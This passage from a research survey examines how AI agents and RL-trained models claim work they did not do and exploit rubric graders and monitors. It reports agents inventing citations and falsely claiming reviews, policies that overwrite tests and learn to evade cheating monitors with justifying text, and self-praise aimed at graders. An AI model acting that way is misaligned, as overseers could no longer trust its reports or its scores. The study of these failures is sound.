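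Claude Opus 5.5, given the same passages and the best-matching entries, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, against 49% for the program. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 bad ones, while the program accepted 7. On the claims the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers both accepted were traceable. It would make sense to use the program to certify what it can, and a language model to choose which of the remaining numbers people should check first.

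Tracing the numbers in a report doesn't verify the explanations around them. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes one case from commercial use in which Claude Fable 5 mixed accurate tables with invented claims about structure. Sánchez argues that every statement should have a "receipt", a link to the evidence behind it. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it does show why correct figures aren't a reason to trust the rest of a report.

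### Simple rules for common failures

Some comparisons are much simpler. Kuznetsov and colleagues build agents that analyse climate data, and they catalogue the agents' failures. One agent retrieved the same temperature data five times and calculated nothing from it. Their system now fails any agent that makes three or more retrievals without producing a derived statistic, such as an average or a trend. An agent that has only downloaded data repeatedly therefore can't pass by claiming to have "analysed the temperature record".

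In another session, an agent wrote a literature review with 21 document identifiers, the codes that point to published papers. Seven of these identifiers had not appeared in any search result the agent saw. The system now checks every identifier against the sources the agent retrieved.

The catalogue is a list of incidents, not a sample, so seven out of 21 isn't an estimate of how often agents invent references. Both rules are also easy to pass. An agent could satisfy the first by calculating one irrelevant average. The agent that claimed to have verified three sources for the ibuprofen question would pass the second as long as it cited papers from its search results, because the rule doesn't require it to open them. Rules like these are best used to filter out the worst cases before a slower check of what the agent did with its sources.

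### When the record itself misleads

Claims that something is missing are especially hard to check. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four agents write 1,440 investment memos from company filings, then checked the claims against the same filings. The agent using OpenAI's Codex wrongly stated 132 times that a company hadn't disclosed a figure. The other three agents made this mistake twice between them. In one memo, the Codex agent reported Home Depot's comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three places, although the earnings release gave a rise of 0.8%.

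An agent that writes "not disclosed" implies that it searched and found nothing. A log could confirm that the agent searched, but the grader has to search the documents again to find out whether the figure was really missing. A false "not disclosed" is also easy to overlook in a long report. Fewer than 2% of each agent's claims contradicted the filings, but between 37% and 41% of each agent's memos contained at least one such claim.

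A tool can also mislead the agent about what its search covered. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive. When a user asked for documents from 1920, the search tool returned 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". The archive held 4,772, but the tool could return only 20 at a time and its output didn't show this limit. Another tool reported that it had searched the full text of a document after reading only the first million characters.

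Jeffries collected 1,200 answers from three models, giving them the same tool results in two wordings, one with the original kind of omission and one that stated the missing facts. Three models also judged whether the tool's output supported a false answer written for each case.

| What the original wording left out | Agent overclaimed: original wording | Agent overclaimed: repaired wording | Judges accepted the false answer: original | Judges accepted the false answer: repaired |
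|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much the tool had searched | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| How many results existed | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Which numbering system an identifier used | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

For the first three faults, the repair reversed all 90 verdicts. The judges had compared the answers with the record correctly both times, but the original record was misleading. The repaired wording sometimes also included instructions on how to treat the result, so the fall in overclaiming isn't due only to the extra facts. In the last row, the agents mostly continued to present a document's number as the number of a scanned page, even when the number was labeled correctly.

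Another test shows that the grader's question matters too. Jeffries took 46 false answers that agents had written under the original wording and had two models judge each one. When the judges saw only the tool's output, they accepted the answers at least 96% of the time, whether they were asked if an answer was supported or if it was correct. When they also saw the missing facts, they accepted 61% when asked about support and none when asked about correctness. A grader that only checks claims against a log is checking for support, so it can approve a false answer without making a mistake.

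Records can also be incomplete or wrong. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records written by the software that runs coding agents and found 33 that would mislead a reader. Almost all came from one program, SWE-agent, and many lacked tool calls that the model had made. A grader using such a record could accuse an agent of inventing a check that it had carried out. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe a similar problem with a tool for searching the scientific literature. After a software update broke the tool, the log recorded each crash as a search that found no relevant documents.

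A log kept by a separate system can reveal some false claims about what an agent did. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), researchers planted a file with the same name as a software component, so that programs could run it by mistake. One agent reported that the planted file had never run, but an independent log recorded 19 executions. The agent may not have known about these runs, so the log doesn't show that the agent lied. The files left at the end weren't reliable evidence, because agents sometimes deleted or overwrote the marker that the planted file created when it ran.

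### Work that a log can't show

Even a perfect log shows only that text reached the model, not that the model understood it. In their experiment, Smyth and colleagues hid defects in the files. When an agent had read every line needed to recognise a defect, it reported the defect 83% of the time. In the other 17% of cases, the log would have supported the claim "I read the relevant code", but the user wouldn't have learned about the defect.

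Reading was clearly useful, though. Agents that had opened every file missed 32% of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%. But in 18% of the runs where the agent had opened every file, it had read less than half of the lines. To assess thoroughness, a grader should therefore check how much of each file the agent read and whether its report includes the defects in those files.

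A claim such as "I considered other explanations" may refer only to private reasoning that the grader can't see, so a missing tool call is no evidence against it. Even developers who keep that reasoning may find it less informative in newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that its misbehaviour is harder to detect from what it writes and does. The most accurate verdict on a claim about private reasoning is often "can't tell", unless the answer includes the other explanations and the reasons for rejecting them.

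## Is penalising unsupported claims enough?

Logs don't record what a model considered privately, and many of the models in these studies have no tool use to log. In these cases the grader can check only the answer, so the natural remedy is to penalise answers that report work without showing it. Two teams report that this made training more stable or stopped the unsupported claims. But a penalty doesn't teach a model to do the work, and in the experiment that examined this most closely, most models learned to evade it.

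### Withholding credit and subtracting marks

People use "penalise" for two different measures. Withholding credit means that "I checked for interactions" no longer earns the eight points for checking. Subtracting marks means that the answer loses points because the sentence is there. *IR³* (2026), a method for repairing models that have learned to exploit their reward, treats these as separate strategies. It divides an estimate of the reward into a clean part and a hacking part. A developer can then train on the clean part alone, or on

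R = R_clean − η × R_hack

where η sets the size of the penalty.

The table applies both measures to the first ibuprofen reply, which misses the dangerous interaction. The last row uses an invented fault criterion worth −8 for claiming to have checked something without giving the result.

| What the grader does | Score with the claim | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Credits the claim | 0.25 | −0.15 |
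| Withholds the credit | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Withholds the credit and subtracts 8 points | −0.55 | −0.15 |

Once the grader withholds credit for unsupported claims, saying that an answer meets a criterion no longer raises its score. But this doesn't discourage a model from doing the work and also praising itself, because the answer scores the same with or without the praise. A developer who wants to remove an established habit of self-praise from good answers too has a reason to subtract points for it.

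### Evidence that a penalty works

He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric in their training data. One required "a clean response without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation". The other required a complete answer, with no cut-off last sentence. They write that the two criteria "fully address this issue in our experiments".

They publish no rates to support this and describe the comparison as qualitative. They report that without the two criteria, the model tended to produce artifacts or overlong answers, but the only example they print is the pair of answers with jokes for a kindergarten class. Their model's score on their own benchmark rose from 51.4 to 58.1, but that gain reflects the whole training method, and they give no score for a run without the added criteria. They also credit fine-tuning the grader on human verdicts with reducing the problem. This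 raised the grader's agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 (an F1 score, where 1 is perfect).

The penalty was also unusually severe. Under their all-or-nothing reward, an answer that failed the self-evaluation criterion received no reward, however good it was otherwise. If the reward had been the fraction of criteria met, failing one of nine would have lowered it by 0.11. He and colleagues also trained models with a fractional reward and with a half-and-half mixture of the two. These scored 53.6 and 55.7 on the benchmark, against 58.1 for all-or-nothing. They don't report whether the self-evaluation came back in those runs, which would have directly tested how much the size of the penalty matters.

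Huang and colleagues took a similar approach. After sorting their model's suspiciously high-scoring answers into patterns, they wrote a separate rubric to detect those patterns and used it in all later training. In their framework, failing such a rubric can cancel the rewards from every other criterion. They report that training became more stable and could run for longer without the earlier spikes in reward, but they don't say how many answers still exploited the grader or how they did so.

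Given these reports, a severe penalty can probably remove conspicuous self-praise, such as a paragraph that begins "I've made sure" and goes through the user's requirements. It is harder to know what happened to shorter or better-hidden claims, since a criterion against "very verbose" self-evaluation arguably permits brief self-evaluation.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a claim earns w points with probability q, and the grader catches it with probability d and subtracts p points. On average the claim changes the score by qw − dp, so it pays whenever

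qw > dp

Suppose the claim is worth 8 points, and the grader credits it 70% of the time and catches it 20% of the time. The average gain is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 points, so the penalty has to exceed 5.6 / 0.2 = 28 points to outweigh it. The ibuprofen rubric has only 20 positive points, so a 28-point penalty would lower an otherwise perfect answer from 1.00 to −0.40 whenever the grader caught one such claim.

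Vague claims need even larger penalties. If the rubric had awarded points to an answer that "considers" the bleeding risk and the safer options, claims to have considered everything could have covered 18 points. At the same rates, the penalty would have to exceed 63.

A much smaller penalty is enough if the grader is less willing to credit the claim. If q falls from 0.7 to 0.1, the average gain before the penalty is 0.8 points, and any penalty above 4 outweighs it. With p = 8, the claim loses 0.8 points on average. But developers can't simply choose q, and warning graders about misleading text has so far only partly helped.

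A grader that takes "I checked" as evidence of checking is also unlikely to mark that sentence as a fault, so a high q usually comes with a low d.

A single value for d also averages over wordings that the grader catches at different rates. For example, a grader might catch "This response is complete" 90% of the time but "The comparison covers each trial" only 20% of the time, while crediting both at the same rate as before. If the two are equally common at first, the grader catches 55% of claims, and a penalty of 12 points looks sufficient because it exceeds the threshold of 5.6 / 0.55, or about 10. But the first wording now loses 5.2 points on average, while the second still gains 3.2. Training would suppress the first and reinforce the second, so the overall catch rate would fall towards 20% without any change in the grader.

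The sum works differently for an all-or-nothing reward. An answer that misses a requirement already gets 0, so the penalty has nothing left to take from it. Adding a claim can only help, since the answer gets 1 if the grader credits the missing item and overlooks the self-praise. Only answers that would have passed anyway have something to lose. If s is the share of answers that would pass without a claim, and the grader's two decisions are independent, adding a claim to every answer changes the average reward by

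(1 − s) × q × (1 − d) − s × d

With s = 0.4 and q = 0.7, the claim is no longer worth making once the grader catches it slightly more than half the time. That catch rate seems achievable for a long paragraph of self-praise, which may be why the rule worked for He and colleagues. But on a prompt so hard that no sampled answer passes honestly, s is zero and the claim is worth making at any catch rate below 100%.

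*IR³* avoids the need to guess the size of the penalty. The developer caps the hacking part of the reward, typically at 10–20% of its original level. The penalty rises automatically while that part is above the cap and falls while it is below. This adjusts p but not d, so a claim that the method doesn't recognise as hacking won't raise the penalty.

### Silence is easier to learn than the work

Even a penalty of the right size only makes an empty answer score higher without a claim than with one. In the earlier GRPO example, two answers did the work (scoring 0.7), three only claimed to have done it (0.9) and three did neither (0.3). The table gives the advantage of each type when the grader credits the claims, when it withholds that credit so that the claim-only answers score 0.3, and when it also subtracts 0.3 from those answers.

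| Type of answer | Claim credited | Credit withheld | Credit withheld, 0.3 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work | +0.28 | +1.73 | +1.52 |
| Only claims to have done it | +1.04 | −0.58 | −1.06 |
| Does neither | −1.23 | −0.58 | +0.05 |

Withholding credit for unsupported claims gives most of the benefit here. Training then strongly reinforces the two real attempts and discourages the other six answers equally. Subtracting marks discourages the claims more strongly, but it also lowers the group's average enough to put the answers that neither attempt the criterion nor claim to meet it slightly above average, even though they have not improved.

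The difference is clearer when no answer in the group does the work. If five answers claim to have done it and three say nothing about it, withholding credit gives all eight the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. Subtracting 0.3 for each false claim gives the silent answers an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77, so the model quickly learns to leave out the claim rather than to do the work.

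Training can reinforce real work only if some sampled answers contain it. In groups where none do, a penalty can still make the answers more honest in a narrow sense, by discouraging claims of a derivation that isn't there. This helps readers, who are less likely to trust an empty answer, but a person asking about warfarin and ibuprofen still doesn't get the warning.

### What false alarms do to honest reports

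A penalty can also discourage true statements. A reply might explain the bleeding risk, name a safer painkiller and truthfully add "I looked this up in an interactions database". The explanation already earns the points for checking, so mentioning the database adds nothing to the score. If the grader wrongly flags that sentence 5% of the time and the penalty is 28 points, including it lowers the score by 1.4 points on average. Even a policy that always does the check would therefore score higher by not mentioning it.

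The reader then loses useful information, because a reply based on a database and one based on the model's memory look the same. Admissions such as "I couldn't confirm the dose" may disappear too, because they are also statements about the model's own work, and a careless grader could flag them along with the unsupported claims.

Sometimes the report is the only sign of the work in the answer, and then it does earn points. If f is the chance of a false alarm, an honest report pays as long as qw > fp. A penalty that deters false claims but spares true ones must therefore lie in the range

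qw / d < p < qw / f

With the earlier numbers and f = 0.05, the penalty must be between 28 and 112 points. But if the grader has only the text, a true "I checked" looks identical to a false one, so it flags both equally often and f equals d. No penalty can then deter false claims without also deterring true ones. Giving the grader a log can help it distinguish them, at least for work done with tools.

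*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a method that rewrites rubrics during training, provides some evidence of what unreliable accusations do. At each step, a judge looked for signs that the highest-scoring answer was exploiting its rubric. If it found any, it rewrote the criterion or added a new one, and failing an added criterion reduced the reward to zero. Other strong models agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions when it could compare the answer with a good reference answer, and with 65.3% when it could not. People reviewing the same kind of decisions agreed with 99.1% and 67.1%, respectively.

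The policy trained with penalties but without reference answers scored 77.4 on InfoBench, a test of instruction following. Ordinary rubric training, which had no such penalties, reached 81.2, and training with penalties and references reached 82.9. On Arena-Hard, however, the policy without references beat ordinary training by 4.4 to 2.0. A penalty based on poor detection can evidently be worse than none on some tasks. The experiment covers all kinds of rubric exploitation, such as returning Python code when the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, so it doesn't show how often honest reports of work triggered a penalty.

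### A grader that has to quote its evidence

Wang and colleagues designed the most careful version of withholding credit. For every criterion, they prompt GPT-4o-mini to judge both whether an ordinary grader would accept the answer and whether the answer still meets the criterion once the grader disregards shortcuts aimed at winning marks. These shortcuts are the forms described earlier, such as remarks addressed to the grader and outlines that the model never carries out, and repetition or padding that makes the coverage look wider.

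For a content criterion, the grader must quote the supporting words exactly from a numbered line of the answer, and a script checks that they are there. The grader can omit the quotation when the support is a property of the whole answer, such as its organisation.

Several rules protect good content in an answer that also contains a boast. The grader may withdraw credit only if it classes the answer as a confirmed case, has high confidence and names the affected criterion. Answers in unclear cases keep their marks. The prompt also forbids scoring a mixed answer as zero overall and leaves the points for real faults unchanged. The second ibuprofen reply would therefore keep its full score even if it opened with "I checked this very thoroughly", though the boast itself would earn no credit.

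Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B regrade the 3,082 answers flagged in their first SFT run with similar instructions. The new verdicts alone lowered the mean score from 0.8297 to 0.4224, and the script's check of the quotations lowered it further to 0.4040. Changing the instructions accounted for about 96% of the drop. This is encouraging because a developer may be able to cut q substantially without a new grader.

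Wang and colleagues used the stricter grader only after training, to regrade finished answers and evaluate models. The policy had learned to score well with the original grader. No policy in the study trained against the stricter one, so none had a chance to adapt to it. The researchers note that better detection of unsupported claims could change which behaviours training reinforces.

One likely adaptation is to supply something quotable. The script checks only that the quoted words appear in the answer, so a sentence such as "A 2019 trial of 4,200 patients found twice as many bleeds", with every detail invented, would pass and look like much better support than "I checked". The prompt also exempts hallucinations, so in a training reward, inventing evidence would be an obvious way to win back the lost marks. Yin and colleagues found that invented citations misled graders far more often than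 a confident tone did.

### What happens when models train against a penalty

We found no experiment that penalised claims of work during training and then counted what replaced them, but experiments on other kinds of cheating give a fair idea of what to expect.

The most favourable result comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who subtracted a fixed penalty whenever their model cheated on number puzzles. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, had learned to cheat from its example solutions and would have cheated on most answers without the penalty. The penalty kept the rate below 20% and preserved the model's ability to solve puzzles honestly. Two attempts to control the cheating through prompts preserved much less of that ability, and one reduced honest success to zero. But the penalty required knowing whether the model had really cheated on each answer. In the inequality, d was close to 1 and f close to 0,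 which no grader achieves for a claim like "I considered the alternatives".

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested penalties with realistic detectors. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could get full marks by overwriting the tests. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, checked each answer for signs of cheating, and flagged answers lost marks. Most of the ten runs, each with the training data in a different order, still ended with the model cheating. On average, the trained models solved problems honestly only slightly better than Qwen3-4B did before this training, and they were far behind models trained on a version where cheating was impossible.

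For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that ran, and their published figures fit a penalty of 3. If the simulated monitor is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are:

cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The 0.35 is the model's success rate around the time cheating usually took off, and the last term accounts for false alarms. Honest attempts score higher here, but with a monitor that is right 70% of the time, the same sum gives 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for honesty. Yet even simulated monitors with 70% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that were equally or more accurate before training. This is probably because the simulated monitors made random mistakes, which have no pattern to learn, while the real monitors had consistent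 blind spots.

The researchers also looked at how the cheating answers changed, which is the nearest available measurement of substitution. The share with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with one, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. So under a penalty, cheating more often came with text that made it look justified. This text probably explains only part of the monitor's failures, because each feature had a very weak correlation with its mistakes. Explanatory comments inside the code, which had the strongest link to the monitor's errors, didn't become more common.

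The evasion the models learned also worked on graders that weren't used in their training. By the end of three of the runs, the accuracy of the monitor used in training had fallen by 43%, and that of three other large models had fallen by 30–34%. A developer who used a second grader to check for evasion would have caught some of it but missed a lot.

Changing the size of the penalty had the effects the inequality suggests. Small or infrequent penalties didn't reduce cheating at all. Larger ones suppressed it more often, but they made avoiding the penalty the main thing to learn. In the harshest version, with a doubled penalty that grew with the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Wong and colleagues also tried removing flagged answers from training instead of subtracting marks, and found no benefit when the monitor was a language model.

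### When a penalty did hold

Better detection helped more than harsher punishment. Four large models performed about equally well as monitors in a test before training, but the more capable ones tended to remain more effective once a policy trained against them. By the end of training, the policy solved 19.4% of problems honestly with GLM 5.1 as the monitor, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3-235B. Letting the monitor reason first made one model better at monitoring and another worse.

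Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to a task closer to invented evidence. The model wrote short biographies of famous people and was rewarded for both the number of facts and their accuracy. It learned to add false details. A penalty from the original monitor did nothing to stop this. After the researchers switched to a stronger monitor, made it flag answers more readily and included easier subjects, the penalty suppressed the behaviour completely. The first two changes were essential.

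The result shows that a penalty can work against fabrication when the monitor can recognise it. A large model contains a lot of information about famous people, so it can detect a false date, but it has no comparable way to detect that nobody opened the interactions database. The researchers also recommend accepting more false alarms to catch more cheating. That advice suits biographies and code, where a false alarm lowers a good answer's score, but their experiments didn't measure whether models stopped making honest statements about their own work.

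Easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. When the untrained model could solve 20% of the problems, all of the runs ended in cheating, compared with 60% when it could solve 49%. This fits the point about sampled answers, since training can reinforce honest solutions when the model often produces them.

### Penalties go out of date

A fixed list of forbidden behaviours seems to help for a while. Li and colleagues added two general criteria against exploiting the rubric to ordinary rubric training. The model did better in comparisons with GPT-4.1's answers than it did without the added criteria, but its performance began to decline after about step 220 of 300. Without the criteria, the decline started around step 100.

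They also compared two ways of enforcing the criteria that their judge added during training. When failing one of these criteria reduced the reward to zero, the model scored 82.9 on InfoBench and 5.3 on Arena-Hard. When the criteria were averaged with the others, the scores were 80.8 and 3.4. Averaging lets a model make up for a failed criterion with marks elsewhere. The researchers warn, however, that zeroing the reward magnifies the harm from a badly written criterion.

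*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that keeps looking for new exploits and adds penalties for them during training. In counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training and produced better, less formulaic answers than the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the behaviours the system had found did not prevent the exploits. But the system can penalise an exploit only after it appears, so each one has some time to spread. The outlines that Wang and colleagues found arose without any penalty, which suggests that a model can have another shortcut easily available.

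Another approach is to make the reward depend on evidence from the start. *MetaRubric* (2026) rewards answers both for covering the required content and for supporting it. It also revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. This is the closest match to training against Wang and colleagues' stricter grader, although it is meant to improve answers in general, not to remove claims.

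Even a grader that never credits an empty claim can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had strong graders compare a trained model with the untrained one it started from, both with and without rubrics. The graders preferred the trained model when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained one when they judged the answers as a whole without them. The rubrics rewarded answers for including the listed points but barely covered precision, relevance or brevity, so a model could score higher by adding more of the listed points while the answer as a whole got worse.

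## What else stops the claim from earning marks?

A penalty deducts marks after the grader has read the claim. Developers can also prevent the claim from earning marks in the first place by changing the criteria, the evidence the grader sees, the grader itself or how training uses the grader's verdicts.

The evidence for these changes is mostly indirect, because no study below counted unsupported claims with and without its remedy. He et al. saw their model praise its own answers but published only examples. Two other teams tested graders on empty or evasive answers, some of which resemble claims to have done the work. The rest measured rubric exploitation or undeserved credit in general.

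### Asking for the result instead of the activity

A developer can rewrite a process criterion to require the finding that the activity should produce. In the ibuprofen rubric, that means deleting "checks for interactions" and moving its eight points to the criterion about the bleeding risk, which is then worth 14. The first reply now scores −0.15 whether or not it includes "I checked", and the second still scores 1.00.

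The criterion "considers edge cases" can be rewritten in the same way. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the highest price in a list, or 0 if the list is empty. The new criterion could be "states the correct output for an empty list", and claiming to have considered edge cases wouldn't meet it. But a model could correctly state that the output is 0 and still write code that crashes. It is safer to have a program call the function with an empty list and check whether it returns 0, because then no sentence in the answer can affect the verdict.

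A rubric for a summary of a drug trial might include the criterion "verifies the figures against the published paper". A rubric writer who has the paper can replace this with "gives the death rate as 4.1% with the drug and 5.3% with the placebo" (the numbers are invented). A model might meet the new criterion from memory, but the reader would still get the right figures.

All three rewrites depend on knowing the result in advance. Suppose a shop owner asks why sales fell in March, and the criterion is "considers other explanations". Nobody can list every good explanation, and a model that found a better one than those on a fixed list would get no marks. The rubric can instead require a second explanation and something in the sales data that counts for or against it. The grader can check whether both are there, but still has to judge whether the explanation is good.

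Some checks find nothing. If a patient's two medicines don't interact, the rewritten criterion becomes "states that there is no known interaction". A model that always gives this answer will often be right without checking, so the rewrite offers little protection. A log of the lookup would be better evidence that the check took place.

A criterion can also be easy to check but useless. *Rubric Dropout* reproduces a rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get a common elbow injury. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires each of two technical names for the injury to appear at least twice. A program could check both, but meeting them wouldn't make the answer more useful to a parent.

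### Finding weak criteria automatically

Rewriting criteria by hand is slow when a training set has thousands of rubrics. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a system that attacks and repairs each rubric before training begins. The prompt for its first draft already tells the rubric writer to "check outcomes rather than prescribing a particular solution". Several language models then take turns:

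1. An attacker writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and it names the defect.
2. The grader marks the answer. The attack goes ahead only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A separate judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repairer changes the rubric, and the grader marks the answer again to confirm that it now loses marks.
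5. A reviewer checks that the repair hasn't damaged the valid criteria.

In one example, a rubric about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris. An answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the repair added a criterion about the city's location. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without a change.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Accuracy was 70.1% with rubrics straight from a language model, 74.0% with the best competing method, and 77.1% with the repaired rubrics. It was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing a full flawed answer. The repaired rubrics also led to the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons after reinforcement learning, although some margins were small. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 42.4 on one measure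 with repaired rubrics and 42.2 with the best alternative.

An obvious way to attack a process criterion is to write "I checked for interactions" and stop there, but Yang and colleagues don't report how many attacks took this form. They also instruct their grader to ignore claims of compliance. If it does, the attack fails and the weak criterion stays in the rubric, where a more lenient grader could still credit the claim. Anyone looking for weak criteria should therefore run the attacks against the grader they will use in training, with the same instructions.

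In CARE, Li and colleagues' method, a judge repairs exploited criteria during training. GPT-4.1 first writes a reference answer to each prompt with the rubric in view, and the judge compares this reference with the highest-scoring answer from the model being trained. If the judge finds no exploit, it looks for the most important difference in quality between the two answers and makes a criterion more demanding.

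One of these changes involved a user's question about how music affects plant growth. The rubric required "detailed examples and specific studies", but the policy could pass with a general discussion of possible mechanisms. The reference answer contained real detail, so the judge added a requirement for at least two named studies or experiments. This rules out a vague claim that "research supports this", but two invented studies would still pass unless the grader can look them up.

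Both parts of CARE seem necessary. Without the repairs, the policy improved quickly but began to decline around step 200. With only the repairs, it was more stable, but its win rate against GPT-4.1's reference answers ended 23 percentage points below the full method's. Over three repeated runs of the full method, the win rate rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300.

Li and colleagues sort the exploits that CARE found into 24 kinds. In one kind, the answer evaluates itself, as in "The assistant has demonstrated excellent skills". They don't report how many exploits were of this kind, so the gains could come almost entirely from the other 23.

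CARE makes each training step 41% longer, from 318 seconds to 449, and someone has to produce and vet the reference answers. Each repair changes only one prompt's rubric and doesn't take effect until training returns to that prompt, about 94 steps later. A phrase like "all requirements are met" can earn marks on thousands of prompts, so it may spread to other prompts while CARE is repairing the first few rubrics.

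### Showing the grader only what it needs

Graders often give credit for something that an answer implies but never states. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (May 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by limiting what the grader can see. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, to answer questions about images.

Their system uses a program to check any criterion with a definite answer. Suppose the image is a train timetable and the correct departure time is 18:15. A language model copies out the time given in the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The model isn't shown the correct time, because it might copy that instead of looking for a time in the response.

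Other criteria require judgement, such as whether an explanation means the same as a reference. For these, the grader sees the question, the answer, the criterion and the written reference, but not the image. If it saw the image, it could work out the solution itself and then credit the answer for it.

The researchers also forbid having the language model decide whether a whole statement is correct while the program only confirms that the model output "true". The same rule would be useful for claims about work done. If a language model outputs "yes" to "Did the response check for interactions?", passing that "yes" to a program doesn't make it more reliable.

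To test the grader, Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 bad answers, 250 each of four kinds. The table shows how often the grader gave undeserved credit on individual criteria.

| What the grader could use | No final answer | Irrelevant answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited evidence and program checks | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
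| No limits on evidence | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program checks | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The safeguards help modestly. They made almost no difference on ordinary answers, where accuracy was between 94.6% and 95.3% in every version, so a developer who tested only on those would probably conclude that the safeguards were pointless.

The test in the last column is the closest of these to testing unsupported claims. The researchers used three tricks to fool the grader. One is a claim to have done a calculation. The answer sets out a complicated formula and asserts that it simplifies to the right result, but never gives the result. The 18.0% covers all three tricks, so the rate for this one is unknown.

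Program checks didn't prevent false credit either. On these deliberately misleading answers, the grader wrongly credited 21.4% of the criteria that ended in a program check and 13.7% of those it judged directly. The program compares values reliably, but a language model must first extract the value from the answer. Another trick was to derive several candidates and then select the wrong one, so the model may well have extracted the correct candidate instead of the final choice.

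Yu and colleagues also changed the scoring so that an answer gets zero reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more essential criteria. If the bleeding risk were an essential criterion in the ibuprofen rubric, the first reply would get zero, whatever credit it received for "I checked".

The trained model scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for their final answers. That comparison combines all the changes, so it doesn't show how much limiting the evidence contributed.

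This approach suits criteria about content. To check a claim about searching or testing, the grader needs the log as well as the answer. For a rubric with both kinds of criteria, the grader should therefore receive different evidence for each kind.

### Removing self-assessments before grading

Another way to limit the evidence is to filter claims such as "I checked this carefully" or "All requirements are met" out of the grader's copy of the answer. The user would still see the full answer.

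None of the studies in this section tested this, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. In the nearest result, one of Liu and Wang's policies scored 12 points higher when IFEval's lenient mode ignored text such as first and last lines, but a program did the grading, so there was no one to persuade.

A filter that deletes such claims would have trouble with sentences that mix a claim and a result. "I checked an interactions database, which lists a serious bleeding risk" contains the one fact the patient needs. Deleting the whole sentence would lose a good answer its marks, so the filter would have to keep the second half. The filter would also miss claims that look like content, such as "The comparison covers each trial". And since the policy would train against the filter as well as the grader, it could learn to use whichever wordings the filter missed.

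Even an imperfect filter could be useful for measurement. If the grader marks each answer with and without its self-assessments, the difference is what those sentences earned, such as the 0.40 in the ibuprofen example. A developer could calculate the average difference on a few hundred answers at each checkpoint and investigate if it starts to rise. Only those answers would need to be graded twice, not every answer in training.

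### Training a better grader

He and colleagues trained their grader on human verdicts. Annotators gave a yes or no, with a reason, for every criterion in each rubric. In one example, an annotator rejected a list of hikes because its headings were bold but not italic or underlined, as the user had asked. The grader, a version of Llama 4 Maverick, first learned to reproduce such verdicts on about 5,000 prompts. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with a reward for each verdict that matched the human one.

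| Grader | Agreement with people (F1) |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 0.515 |
| After learning from examples | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, no extra training | 0.723 |

The training made a large difference, but an off-the-shelf reasoning model from OpenAI did about as well without it. Paying for human verdicts therefore makes most sense when a developer needs a grader it can run itself, or when the criteria are unusual.

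He and colleagues say that the trained grader was harder to exploit than the untrained one, but they support this only with examples such as the dragon-themed party invitation.

Agreement on ordinary answers also doesn't reliably predict how a grader will handle misleading ones. Yu and colleagues trained their grader too, and its accuracy on ordinary answers rose from 71.7% to 95.0%, but the same grader gave undeserved credit on 18.0% of criteria when the answers were written to fool it.

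Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a grader to reject empty answers. They began the work after one of their training runs collapsed. In that run, Qwen2.5-72B graded a policy's answers to problems by comparing them with reference solutions. The answers shrank to openings of fewer than 30 tokens that announced a solution and then stopped, and Qwen2.5-72B kept accepting them.

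The researchers already had 160,000 graded answers to train on. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. A typical one says that the solver needs to find the mode, median and average of some donations. These openings sound like the start of a good answer but solve nothing, so the researchers labelled all 20,000 as failures and added them to the training data.

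They then tested graders on ten contentless answers that weren't in the training data, across five sets of questions.

| Grader | Wrongly accepted, average | Wrongly accepted, worst case |
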